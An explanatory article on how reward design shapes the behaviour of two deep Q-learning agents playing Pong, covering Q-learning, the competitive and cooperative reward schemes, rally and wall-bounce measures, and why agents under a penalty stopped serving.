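# How reward design changes what multi-agent reinforcement learners do with a ball: holding it, passing it and keeping it off the walls

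## Learning from reward when another learner is in the game

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, two or more programs learn at the same time in the same environment, by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) had two copies of one such program control the two paddles in Pong, the video game in which a ball goes back and forth across a screen. The copies played to beat each other under one set of rewards, but kept the ball in play for as long as they could under another set that differed in two numbers. Nobody programmed either way of playing. The question is how changing two numbers can make that difference, and how much of the difference is due to the change.

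### Rewards, policies and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes a game, chooses actions and learns from reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In ordinary Pong, the reward is +1 when the ball gets past the other paddle, −1 when it gets past the agent's own, and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

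Since rewards arrive at different times, the agent needs a way to add them up. The usual one is the discounted return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward once for every time step by which it lies further in the future. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use γ = 0.99 as their default. At that setting a penalty of −1 that lies 100 time steps off weighs about −0.37 now, and one that lies 500 steps off weighs less than a hundredth of a point.

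A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward that follows from a given action in a given situation. An agent with accurate Q-values has no further need to plan, because it can simply take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects the estimates after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward that followed and s′ the next situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among all the actions a′ open to the agent in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate, better founded than the old one because it includes a reward the agent actually received. The square bracket is the gap between the two estimates, and the learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap a single update closes.

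In an invented example of this update, a paddle stands a little below an approaching ball, the Q-values for moving up and for standing still are both −0.40, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The agent moves up, receives 0 and arrives level with the ball, where its best Q-value is −0.10. The new estimate is 0 + 0.99 × (−0.10) = −0.099, which is 0.301 higher than the old one, so the Q-value for moving up rises by a tenth of that, to about −0.37. On another occasion the agent stands still in the same situation and the ball goes past. The reward is −1, and if the best Q-value after a lost ball is 0, the new estimate is −1 and the Q-value for standing still drops to −0.46. Moving up now has the higher value, so the policy selects it. The penalty comes only when the agent misses the ball, but repeated updates carry its effect back, one step at a time, to the earlier moves that led to the miss.

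Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these corrections lead to the right Q-values with probability 1 under certain conditions. Rewards must be bounded. The agent must keep a separate table entry for each pair of situation and action, and must try every pair infinitely many times. For each pair, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. The set-up of the proof also assumes that the average reward and the chances of each next situation depend only on the present situation and the agent's action.

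The agent has to keep trying every action, so it chooses some of its actions at random. The share it chooses this way is called the exploration rate, ε (epsilon). An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might settle early on a mediocre one and never discover a better one. For the Pong agents, ε started at 1, which means entirely random play, fell to 0.05 over the first million time steps and stayed there for the rest of training, so even a skilled agent still chose 5% of its actions at random.

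A table of Q-values for Pong's screen images would be too large to store, because each distinct image would need its own entries. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes screen images as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the square of the gap in the update rule. The version that Google DeepMind published in 2015, which the Tartu group adapted, has two features that stabilize training. A replay memory stores past experience, which training samples at random, and a second copy of the network, updated only at intervals, supplies the Q-values for the fresh estimate. The theorem still does not apply, and Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the Pong study, that no convergence proof covers Q-learning with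 networks of this kind, even for a single agent.

### When the other side learns too

A second learner adds a different difficulty. Suppose that a steep shot into the corner beats the opponent half the time and that a point earns +1. Counting only the reward from that shot, its value is 0.5. If the opponent then learns to reach nine out of ten such shots, the value falls to 0.1, even though the rules and the agent's own policy have not changed. The last condition on Watkins and Dayan's list fails because the result of an action depends on the other agent's policy, which keeps changing. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states this in general form and concludes that the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer hold.

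Independent learners each learn alone and treat the others as part of the environment, so an agent treats the opposing paddle much as it treats a wall. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such an agent still depends on the others, because their actions help produce the rewards and observations from which it learns, but it has no representation of them as learners. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a form of bounded rationality, in which no agent reasons about how another is learning. The update rule also creates a small asymmetry. Its max term assumes that the agent will take its best action from the next step on, so the agent's estimates account for the other agent's stray moves but not its own future ones.

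*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, reports that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings but often perform acceptably in practice. *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) has since given approximate guarantees for independent Q-learning, using new arguments because the single-agent proofs do not carry over directly. With deep networks, convergence still has to be checked by experiment. Tampuu and colleagues stopped training after 50 rounds of 250,000 time steps because the predicted Q-values had stabilised. This is fair evidence that learning had settled down, but it does not show that the agents had found the best available play or that another pair would settle on the same play.

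The Pong agents learned in self-play, which means training an agent against or alongside copies of itself or other agents that are also learning. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses the term only for an agent that plays copies of itself, while Tampuu and colleagues apply it to training against any adaptive opponent. Self-play is attractive because the opponent's skill grows along with the agent's, so the game never stays too easy or too hard for long. Its known weakness, according to Samvelyan, is that policies can cycle, with the agent losing the ability to beat versions of itself that it used to beat. Success in self-play also does not show that an agent can play with agents it has not trained with, so researchers test this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

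### Opposed, shared and mixed rewards

A reward scheme is a table of what each agent receives for each event in the game. In Pong, only two events carry a reward: the left agent puts the ball past the right one, or the reverse. Ordinary Pong has opposed rewards, also known as zero-sum rewards because the two agents' rewards for each event add up to zero.

| Opposed | Left agent scores | Right agent scores |
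|---|---|---|
| Left agent receives | +1 | −1 |
| Right agent receives | −1 | +1 |

With shared rewards both agents receive the same number whatever happens. The Tartu group's version penalises both for every lost ball.

| Shared | Left agent scores | Right agent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left agent receives | −1 | −1 |
| Right agent receives | −1 | −1 |

A shared reward gives the agents the same interests, but the reward values determine what those interests are. A table with +1 in all four cells would also be shared, and it would reward both agents for losing the ball. (Tampuu and colleagues considered rewarding both players for each lost ball and expected nothing interesting from it.) Another common method is to give each agent the sum of both agents' rewards, as *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) does to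 train cooperative policies. In ordinary Pong, this sum would be zero for every event, so the agents would have nothing to learn from. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that training on a summed reward is equivalent to having one "super-agent" control both players, which restores the single-agent guarantees. Two independent learners with a shared penalty do not get those guarantees, because each still faces a partner whose policy is changing.

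Mixed rewards fall between opposed and identical rewards. The Pong experiment produces them by varying ρ (rho), the reward an agent receives for putting the ball past the other agent. The agent that concedes always receives −1.

| Mixed | Left agent scores | Right agent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left agent receives | ρ | −1 |
| Right agent receives | −1 | ρ |

A ρ of +1 gives the opposed scheme and a ρ of −1 the shared one. At ρ = 0.5, scoring is still much better for each agent than conceding, but the two agents together lose half a point on every ball.

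### Social dilemmas and conventions

Mixed rewards make room for a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all do so. The standard formal treatment gives two players a choice between cooperating and defecting, and uses four letters for the payoffs. R is what each receives when both cooperate and P what each receives when both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (for temptation) and the cooperator S (for sucker). Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when in addition either T > R, which they label greed, or P > S, which they label fear. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the same inequalities. Three textbook games satisfy them in different ways:

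| Game | R | S | T | P | Motive for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |

Lerer and Peysakhovich define social dilemmas more narrowly. They call policies cooperative if they maximise the two players' combined reward, and they count a game as a social dilemma only if no pair of cooperative policies is an equilibrium, meaning a pair from which neither player gains by departing alone. This excludes Stag Hunt, because a player whose partner cooperates earns 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. Their definition fits the plain-language one better, since it requires that a player can gain by acting selfishly. It also excludes games with purely shared rewards, where whatever is best for the pair is best for each player.

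No single action in Pong counts as cooperating. Leibo and colleagues stress that in a game that unfolds over time, cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies, and often matters of degree. They sort trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones by some measurable behaviour, play them against each other, and check whether the average payoffs satisfy the social dilemma inequalities. The result depends on which behaviour the researcher chooses and where they set the threshold.

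Agents with identical interests can still fail to coordinate. Two paddles might pass the ball along the top of the screen or along the bottom, and either works as long as both paddles choose the same one. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, which each agent follows because the others do. Lerer and Peysakhovich call cooperative policies exchangeable if one player's half of any good pair also works with the other player's half of any other good pair. When policies are not exchangeable, the players have a coordination problem on top of any dilemma, and a convention solves the coordination problem.

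### What counts as emergent

Tampuu and colleagues call their agents' play emergent without defining the word. A workable definition is behaviour that neither the reward scheme nor the code specifies. By that standard, keeping the ball in play is a borderline case, since penalising every lost ball nearly specifies it. Passing the ball horizontally, which the Pong agents also learned, is a clearer case because the reward scheme contains nothing about angles. A shaping reward, an extra reward for an intermediate step such as touching the ball, makes that step less emergent because the designer directly rewards something the agents might have discovered without it.

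A behaviour that the reward table doesn't list may depend on more than the table. Leibo and colleagues show this clearly in a game called Gathering, where two agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a time, but firing earns nothing. The experimenters kept these rewards fixed and varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and removal lasted long, and less where apples were plentiful and removal was brief.

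Pong also has features of this kind. A paddle at the upper edge of the field can stray in only one direction, which makes the edge a good place for agents that still occasionally move at random. The available actions also affect what an agent can learn. A Pong agent can move up, move down, stand still or serve, and it could not learn to withhold the serve if the game put the ball back into play automatically. Some football simulations supply ready-made skills, such as a pass to a chosen team-mate. An agent with that skill can learn when to pass and to whom, but the pass itself is pre-programmed.

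## Pong with opposed rewards and with a shared penalty

Tampuu and colleagues needed a competitive two-player game that a small change to the rewards could make cooperative. The Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets learning programs play Atari 2600 games, supported 61 games at the time, but only a handful had a two-player mode. Both players had to act at once, which excluded Breakout, where they take turns. Deep Q-learning also had to be able to play the single-player version above human level, which excluded Wizard of Wor because its labyrinths were too hard. Pong met these conditions, agents could learn it fairly quickly, and DeepMind's code already supported it.

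### Two networks and one screen

DeepMind's code could control only one player, so the Tartu group altered it to let two networks each send an action to the game and receive a reward. Pong shows the whole field to both players, so both networks took the same screen images as input. Each agent received only those images and its own reward, not the ball's coordinates or any message from the other agent. Each agent could take four actions, including "fire", which serves the ball.

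The agents saw and acted on only every fourth frame of the game, and "frame" in the group's results means one of these visible frames. Training lasted 50 rounds, or 12.5 million time steps. After each round, the group had the two current networks play ten test games with different random seeds. The exploration rate, which is the chance of a random move, was 0.01 in these tests, compared with 0.05 late in training. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so ten games contain at least 210 rallies.

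One pair of agents trained under the opposed scheme, with +1 for scoring, and another under the shared penalty, with −1 for scoring. Members of the group emphasise in *How friendly is your AI?*, an article on the robotics news site Robohub, that the reward for scoring was the only difference between the two cases. The rewards were also equally strong. For the journal version, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that their absolute values added up to the same total in every scheme, but with scoring rewards of +1 and −1 the totals are equal without rescaling. A difference in play between the two pairs therefore cannot come from one pair having learned from stronger rewards.

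### Three measures from the game's memory

The group built three measures of play from counts of bounces and several other events in the console's memory. They used the debugger in Stella, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 on a modern computer, to find where these counts are stored. The debugger lets a user inspect the memory while a game runs.

Paddle-bounces are the number of times the paddles hit the ball in one rally. Agents that play at random almost never hit it. Wall-bounces are the number of times the ball hits the top or bottom wall per paddle hit, so a ball that goes straight across adds none and a steep one may add two or more. Serving time is the number of frames between losing the ball and putting it back into play.

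The first measure, the number of paddle-bounces, is easy to misread. With a shared penalty, both agents try to keep the rally going, so more bounces mean better play. With opposed rewards, each agent tries to win the rally. Better defence makes rallies longer and better attack makes them shorter, so the count can stay flat while both agents improve a great deal.

### Opposed rewards

Under opposed rewards, neither agent could hit the ball at first. Both improved steadily, and after 50 rounds the average rally had 7.15 ± 1.01 paddle-bounces (± gives the spread over the ten test games). The ball hit a wall 0.87 ± 0.08 times per paddle-bounce. Tampuu and colleagues report that either agent could win a rally regardless of who served, and that rallies could last a long time even after the ball sped up. The agents also put the ball back into play quickly.

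Rallies get longer as defence improves and shorter as attack improves, so the rise in their length from almost nothing to seven shows that the agents' defence improved faster than their attack. This isn't surprising, because an agent has to learn to reach the ball and return it before it can learn to aim it.

The group also recorded each network's Q-values during play. Under the opposed scheme, when the ball travels towards an agent, that agent's Q-value drops and its opponent's rises, and this reverses after the return. In one example, the ball is moving rapidly upwards towards the right paddle, and the left agent's Q-value is high because the right paddle is unlikely to reach the ball. The left agent's Q-value falls when the ball changes direction. The swings are larger when the ball is faster. Tampuu and colleagues suggest this may be because there is less time to make up for a bad position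 or a random move.

They attribute the drop in estimated value before each return to random actions, which make up at least 5% of an agent's actions in training, so even a well-trained agent may miss. This explanation is probably incomplete, because an agent's Q-values do not account for its own future random moves. A steep or fast ball can be out of reach even if the agent makes no random moves from then on, and that would lower the estimate at any exploration rate.

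### Why both agents were too optimistic

Since opposed rewards cancel out, two equally good agents should expect about zero on average. In most situations, however, both networks predicted about +0.5.

Tampuu and colleagues attribute this to a known bias of Q-learning, which comes from taking the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that all four actions in some situation are worth 0, and that the network estimates them at −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. The estimates are right on average, but the update rule uses the highest, +0.2. The excess then enters the estimate for the previous situation, where the same thing happens again. Double Q-learning, the remedy they mention, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to select the best action and the other to value it. An action that the first set overestimates by chance will usually not be overestimated as much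 by the second.

There may be another cause, which they do not discuss. The estimates allow for the opponent's random moves but not for the agent's own, so each network is in effect estimating how an agent that never moves at random would do against an opponent that takes one action in twenty at random. Both estimates can be above zero and still be correct, because they describe different games. It is not clear how much of the 0.5 comes from this. Training both agents further with random moves switched off would help to find out, since that would remove the second cause and leave the first.

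In either case the optimism need not harm the agents' play. An agent chooses its action by the order of the Q-values, so adding 0.5 to all of them does not change its choice. Tampuu and colleagues likewise note that biased Q-values do not have to produce a biased policy. The bias would harm play only where it is larger for some actions than for others, and the curves cannot show whether this happens because they show only how each agent rates a situation as a whole.

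### A shared penalty

With −1 for both agents at every lost ball, the results after the same amount of training were very different.

| Reward for scoring | Paddle-bounces per rally | Wall-bounces per paddle hit |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (opposed) | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 ± 0.08 |
| −1 (shared) | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |

The average rally was about ninety times as long, and the ball hardly ever touched a wall. The agents also became slow to serve, because under this scheme putting the ball in play can only lead to a penalty.

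Agents with a shared penalty have a reason to return the ball flat as well as to return it at all. Suppose that a steep return makes the other agent miss 20% of the time and a flat one 2% of the time (again invented numbers), and count only the reward that follows from that shot. Under opposed rewards, the steep return is worth +0.20 and the flat one +0.02, so the steep one is better. The shared penalty changes only the sign, making them worth −0.20 and −0.02, so the flat one is better. The agent need not recognise the other paddle as a partner, because the −1 it receives when that paddle misses is enough to lower the value of a shot that is hard to reach.

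The Q-value curves fit this account. Under the shared penalty the agents never receive a positive reward, so an accurate estimate can never be above zero, and the two agents' curves no longer mirror each other. The estimates are mildly negative while the ball is slow, fall clearly when it speeds up, and drop together once the ball is certain to go out. As in the opposed scheme, the networks had learned that a fast ball is more likely to lead to a miss.

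### The rally at the upper edge

In the best rallies, both paddles sit at the upper edge of the field and send the ball straight across to each other. Tampuu and colleagues write that the pair can keep the ball in play indefinitely this way.

This works mostly because of geometry. A ball that travels horizontally arrives at the height at which it left, so a receiving paddle already at that height need not move. The ball then strikes the same part of the paddle as it did the time before and should come off at the same angle, so the exchange repeats. Neither player has to move its paddle or estimate where the ball will arrive. A faster ball is harder to return in ordinary play because it leaves less time to get into position, but this matters little when the paddles are already in position.

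This account assumes that the angle of the return depends on where the ball hits the paddle. That was true of the original arcade machine. Pong-Story's *ATARI PONG E CIRCUIT ANALYSIS & LAWN TENNIS* explains that its circuit divided the paddle into segments, and that the segment the ball hit controlled the ball's vertical motion, while the horizontal motion reversed. A ball that hit the middle went straight back. The Atari 2600 game is a separate program and may not follow exactly the same rule, but a rally that stays flat for hundreds of hits suggests a similar one.

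Any height would do if the agents made no random moves, but they still make some, and these displace a paddle less often at the edge. If the game chooses a random action from the four with equal chances, both up and down displace a paddle in the middle of the field, but only down displaces one at the upper edge. With 5% random actions, a paddle is therefore randomly displaced on 2.5% of time steps in the middle and 1.25% at the edge. With the 1% used in testing, this falls to 0.5% and 0.25%.

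Recovering from a stray move is probably also easier at the edge. Tampuu and colleagues observed that a paddle that had strayed moved back towards the edge in the next time step. In the middle of the field, an agent has to move back the right distance, and it can easily go too far because it chooses an action only on every fourth frame. At the edge, the field stops the paddle in the right place, so an agent could hold its position with a very simple policy of moving up by default. The edge also puts both paddles at the same height without either agent having to match the other's position, an advantage the group does not mention.

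The rewards don't distinguish the upper edge from the lower one, and by the argument above the lower one should work just as well. The group gives no reason why this pair ended up at the top. It may have happened by chance during training and then become a convention, or the way the game launches the ball may favour one side.

### How often the pair managed it

The pair did not always play like this. In the 2015 version, Tampuu and colleagues write that the agents reach the stable position only in some rallies, that this might depend on how the ball is served, and that choosing an action only on every fourth frame makes the position harder to reach. In the journal version, they write that the agents reach it in every game, though not necessarily in every rally. The two statements are compatible because a game contains at least 21 rallies.

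They do affect how to read the average of 655. It could come from 21 rallies of about 655 hits each, or from twenty rallies of ten hits and one of about 13,500. The group does not report a median or the share of rallies that reached the edge, so it is hard to tell what a typical rally looked like. The large spread, ± 543 over ten games, shows that some games had far more of the long rallies than others. If that figure is a standard deviation, the average is uncertain by about 170 hits in either direction, which is far too little to account for the difference from seven.

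The spread covers ten games played by one trained pair, so it does not show what another pair would have learned from the same rewards. The group reports no repeated training runs for either scheme. It did train a second pair with a slightly milder penalty for scoring, and that pair also learned to keep the ball going in a straight line, which makes it less likely that the first result was an accident. Two pairs are still too few to tell whether most would find the upper edge.

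### Serves and the early wall-bounces

Wall-bounces per paddle hit fell during training under both schemes. Much of the fall came from rallies getting longer, so it does not by itself show that competing agents learned to play flatter. Tampuu and colleagues explain that the game often launches the ball at a sharp angle, so it hits a wall once before it reaches a paddle. If one agent returns such a serve flat and the other misses, the rally has one wall hit and one paddle hit, a ratio of 1.0, although neither agent played an angled shot. With ten flat returns the ratio is 0.1, and with 655 it is below 0.002. Early in training, rallies are so short that the serve accounts for much of the count. The group left the first ten rounds out of its plots of this measure because there were too few paddle hits to give a steady number.

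However, the serve cannot explain the difference between the two trained pairs. In a rally of seven hits, a single wall-bounce from the serve adds about 0.14 wall-bounces per hit. More than 0.7 of the opposed pair's 0.87 must therefore come from the agents' own returns.

Multiplying the averages gives roughly six wall hits per rally for the opposed pair (7.15 × 0.87) and, allowing for rounding, between three and ten for the shared-penalty pair. So the cooperating pair may have hit the walls about as often per rally as the competing pair, and made some 650 additional hits that went straight across. That would fit a rally that begins with a few angled shots and then settles at the edge. It would also mean that the shared-penalty figure of 0.01 describes the long rallies almost exclusively, and may considerably overstate how flat the pair's play was in its short rallies.

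The training curves offer some evidence that the agents did more than happen upon one very flat kind of rally. Tampuu and colleagues note that wall-bounces fell gradually while paddle-bounces rose abruptly. If the long rallies alone had caused the low wall-bounce count, the two measures should have changed together. The gradual fall suggests that the agents were already playing flatter before the very long rallies appeared, although the fading effect of the serve would account for part of the fall.

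### Whether angled shots are aggressive

Tampuu and colleagues suggest that hitting the ball at sharp angles is characteristic of competitive play, and that the number of wall-bounces per paddle hit can serve as an estimate of how aggressive the play is. Two results support this. Agents rewarded for each other's misses play many angled shots, while agents penalised for each other's misses play almost none. The hitter's Q-values also rise when the ball is moving steeply away from the opposing paddle.

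But the comparison equally supports a weaker claim, that agents play angled shots unless they have a reason not to. Returning the ball flat takes some precision, and an agent that has no reason to control the angle will hit the ball with any part of the paddle. If so, the shared penalty taught one pair to flatten its shots, and the other pair kept playing angled ones because the opposed rewards didn't teach it to stop. The change in wall-bounces over training fits this reading somewhat better. If the competing agents had learned to use angled shots to beat each other, we would expect them to play more of them as they improved. Instead, their wall-bounces slowly decreased. The fading effect of the serve may well hide a small increase in angled shots, but the published curve shows no sign of one.

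A fast, flat ball can also beat an opponent in Pong, without adding to the wall count. Tampuu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the ball's average speed or how often the agents hit it with the side of the paddle, because that would have meant analysing the screen images frame by frame. They considered such measures useful but unnecessary for a first description. In Robohub, the group says the competing agents learned to send the ball back "with speed", but this is an impression from watching them play. The speed might have been easier to obtain than they supposed. *Enhancing Two-Player Performance Through Single-Player Knowledge Transfer* (2024) trained agents for two-player Atari games on the console's memory alone. That could hardly have worked unless the memory recorded where the objects on the screen were, and the ball's speed can be calculated from its position in successive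 frames.

The Farama Foundation, which maintains a current version of the two-player environment, identifies its Pong with the Atari cartridge *Video Olympics*. According to the cartridge's 1977 manual, the fire button serves the ball but can also change a return during a rally. A player who presses it at the moment of contact gets a faster return in some variations of the game and a sharper angle in others, an effect called "Whammy". The two-player variations include game 3, which has the faster return, and game 4, which has the sharper angle. Tampuu and colleagues describe fire only as the action that launches the ball and do not say which variation their agents played.

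The variation affects what the wall count can show. In game 4 an agent could produce a sharp angle on purpose by pressing the button as the ball arrived, and the count would include at least some of these attacks. In game 3 the same button would speed up the ball instead, and the count would miss the attacks. In either game, recording how often each agent chose fire at the moment of contact and comparing the two schemes would test aggression more directly than counting walls. If the competing pair pressed the button on contact far more often than the cooperating pair, and more often than random actions would produce, that would be good evidence that they had learned to attack.

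## Why the Pong agents stopped serving

After a point in Pong, play resumes only when the agent that has just scored presses "fire". If the scoring reward ρ is zero or negative, that agent cannot gain anything from another rally and may lose something, so it does best to leave the button alone. Tampuu and colleagues trained a pair of agents under each of nine values of ρ and measured their average serving times:

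| Scoring reward (ρ) | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|
| 1 (opposed) | 113.87 ± 40.30 |
| 0.75 | 129.03 ± 38.81 |
| 0.5 | 147.69 ± 41.02 |
| 0.25 | 275.90 ± 38.69 |
| 0 | 407.64 ± 100.79 |
| −0.25 | 449.18 ± 99.53 |
| −0.5 | 433.39 ± 98.77 |
| −0.75 | 591.62 ± 302.15 |
| −1 (shared) | 393.34 ± 138.63 |

When the reward for scoring (ρ) was positive, agents served sooner as it increased. When ρ was zero or negative, they waited roughly 400 frames before serving in all but one scheme.

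### Serves by accident

The game always restarted eventually because the agents still made random moves. In the tests they chose 1% of their actions at random from the four available, so an agent that never chose to serve would still press fire with a probability of 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.0025 per time step, or once in 400 steps on average. Tampuu and colleagues do not show this calculation, but it agrees with the figures they give for restarts by random actions alone, which are "a bit more than 400 frames" in the 2015 version and 400 time steps in the journal version. This agreement confirms that the table counts only the frames on which the agents act. A wait of 400 such steps takes 1,600 frames of the game, or about 27 seconds at 60 frames per second.

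The spread between games also roughly fits waits that end by chance. Such waits have a standard deviation about as large as their average, and a game of Pong contains between 21 and 41 of them, so the average wait in each game should have a spread of about 60 to 90 frames. The group found about 100 at ρ = 0, −0.25 and −0.5, which is a little more, but ten games give only a rough estimate of a spread.

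The average wait at ρ = −0.75, 592 frames, is too long to be explained by avoiding the serve alone. An agent that never chooses to serve will still press fire by accident after about 400 frames on average, and over at least 210 waits the average should fall within about 60 frames of that. Some presses may have failed to launch the ball, or the count may have included time unrelated to the serve. Tampuu and colleagues describe all the times for ρ ≤ 0 as around 400 and do not comment on this one.

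A wait of 400 frames shows that an agent does not choose to serve, but it does not explain why. A network that had never learned what the serve button does would wait just as long. The training curves make this explanation unlikely, because in the 2015 version serving time rose during training under the shared penalty and fell abruptly under opposed rewards. The measure also has a ceiling. An agent waits about 400 frames whether it would lose a little or a lot by serving, so serving time cannot distinguish ρ = 0 from ρ = −1.

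### When serving pays

Suppose the server wins the rally with probability p. It receives ρ if it wins and −1 if it loses, so its expected reward is

pρ − (1 − p) = p(1 + ρ) − 1

Not serving gives a reward of 0, so serving is better when p is greater than 1/(1 + ρ). This threshold is 0.50 at ρ = 1, 0.57 at 0.75, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.80 at 0.25. At ρ = 0, even a server that is certain to win gets 0, and with a negative ρ its reward is negative whether it wins or loses. The true thresholds are probably somewhat higher, because the formula ignores later rallies. A server that loses also gives the next serve to its opponent, who can use it when the odds are good.

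Tampuu and colleagues make a similar argument in the journal version, without the formula. Between equal agents, p is 0.5 and each agent's expected reward from a rally is (ρ − 1)/2, which is negative for every ρ below 1. They add that when ρ is positive, serving may still be a good choice in particular situations, such as when the opponent's paddle is badly placed. Fewer situations favor serving as ρ falls, so they expected agents to take longer to serve.

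The wait grew roughly in step with the threshold. It rose only from 114 to 148 frames as the threshold went from 0.50 to 0.67, then jumped to 276 at 0.80 and reached the level of chance at 1. The first three waits are so close that they may not really differ. The jump to 276 is much too large to be noise in the test games, although it could be a peculiarity of the one pair trained at that threshold.

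However, the thresholds do not explain why the agents served as readily as they did. At ρ = 0.5 the average rally between equals is worth −0.25, yet the pair waited 148 frames instead of 400. The agents may have waited for an opening and then served. The networks may also have overestimated the value of a rally. If they were off by about 0.5, as the networks with opposed rewards were, their estimate would have been +0.25 instead of −0.25, and serving would have seemed worthwhile almost every time. Recording where the other paddle stood at each deliberate serve would help decide between these explanations, since an agent that waits for an opening should serve mostly when that paddle is out of place.

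### Postponing a penalty

Delaying serves does not reduce the total penalty in a game that runs to the end. One side has to reach 21 points, so under the shared penalty each agent loses a total of 21 to 41 points in reward. The loss is smallest at 21–0, when the fewest balls are lost. The journal version describes an agent's goal as the largest total reward over a game, and delaying serves does not help with that goal. But the agents learn discounted Q-values, in which a later penalty counts for less.

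If γ = 0.99 and a rally is certain to end in a penalty of −1 after 100 time steps, serving now is worth −0.37. Serving 100 steps from now is worth −0.13, and serving 300 steps from now is worth about −0.02. Each further step of waiting shrinks the loss by 1%, so serving is never the best choice. An accurate Q-value for waiting would be 0, because it doesn't account for the agent's own accidental presses.

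Those presses do reduce the benefit of waiting. If an accidental serve has probability q on each step, the average weight on the outcome of the coming rally, compared with serving at once, is

q / (1 − γ(1 − q))

With γ = 0.99 and the q of 0.0025 used in testing, the penalty's weight is 0.20, so leaving the serve to chance removes about four fifths of it. Late in training, when 5% of actions were random, an accidental serve came every 80 steps on average and the weight was 0.56. Waiting therefore still benefited the agents while they were learning, but by less than the test results suggest.

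Discounting may also explain why the agents with a positive ρ did not serve at once. The pair with opposed rewards took 114 steps, or more than seven seconds, to serve, whereas an agent that always preferred to serve would need only a step or two. Tampuu and colleagues had concluded that these agents serve as soon as possible, because the server's Q-value rises slightly as soon as it has launched the ball. If a serve is worth +0.5, waiting one more step reduces that value by only 1%, or 0.005, and a network's estimates can easily be wrong by that much. If a serve is worth −0.37, an agent that serves instead of never serving loses the full 0.37. We should therefore expect agents to learn to withhold a bad serve more reliably than they learn to make a good one promptly.

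### A paused game of Tetris

In 2013 a program called playfun, which plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. A companion program uses a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up, and playfun counts a rise in those numbers as progress. It tries many sequences of button presses in an emulator and keeps the one that scores best. Unlike the Pong agents, it does not learn from rewards. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly and completed no lines, then paused just before the next piece would have ended the game and left it paused.

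Like the Pong agents, playfun could stop play, and stopping scored better than any continuation it had found. However, it needed no penalty for losing. Its author suspects that the program even scores a paused game as modest progress, because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising. Playfun could also predict the end of the game by simulating it, whereas the Pong agents had to lose many balls before they learned to avoid serving.

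Playfun also paused on its last life in Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles. It stopped for about a thousand frames while it searched, then carried out a sequence that killed three monsters. A Pong agent with a positive ρ might similarly hold back the serve until the other paddle was out of place. The pause in Tetris is more like the agents' behavior under the schemes with ρ ≤ 0, except that playfun made no random moves that would have restarted the game.

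### Timers on the serve

Later developers of two-player Atari games treated stalling as a fault to correct. In *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, Black, Terry and Santos (2020) extended that software to 18 multiplayer games. In four of them (Double Dunk, Othello, Tennis and Video Checkers), a player could hold up the game indefinitely by not acting, so they made any player who stalls for several hundred frames lose the game. Pong is not among the four. All four are zero-sum games, in which stalling can help the weaker player. In Pong with opposed rewards, the serving threshold is 0.5, so an agent that expects to win fewer than half its rallies does better by not serving.

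Current documentation describes a milder rule that does cover Pong. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, a player who does not serve within two seconds of receiving the ball gets −1, and the timer starts again. The foundation allows three seconds in Tennis and, in Double Dunk, two seconds to choose a play. Two seconds is 30 time steps in the Tartu group's experiment, so even the pair with opposed rewards, at 114 steps, would often have incurred the penalty. It is unclear whether the Pong timer is still active. The page describes it in the present tense, but its version history lists "No action timer" for version 2, and the current version is 3.

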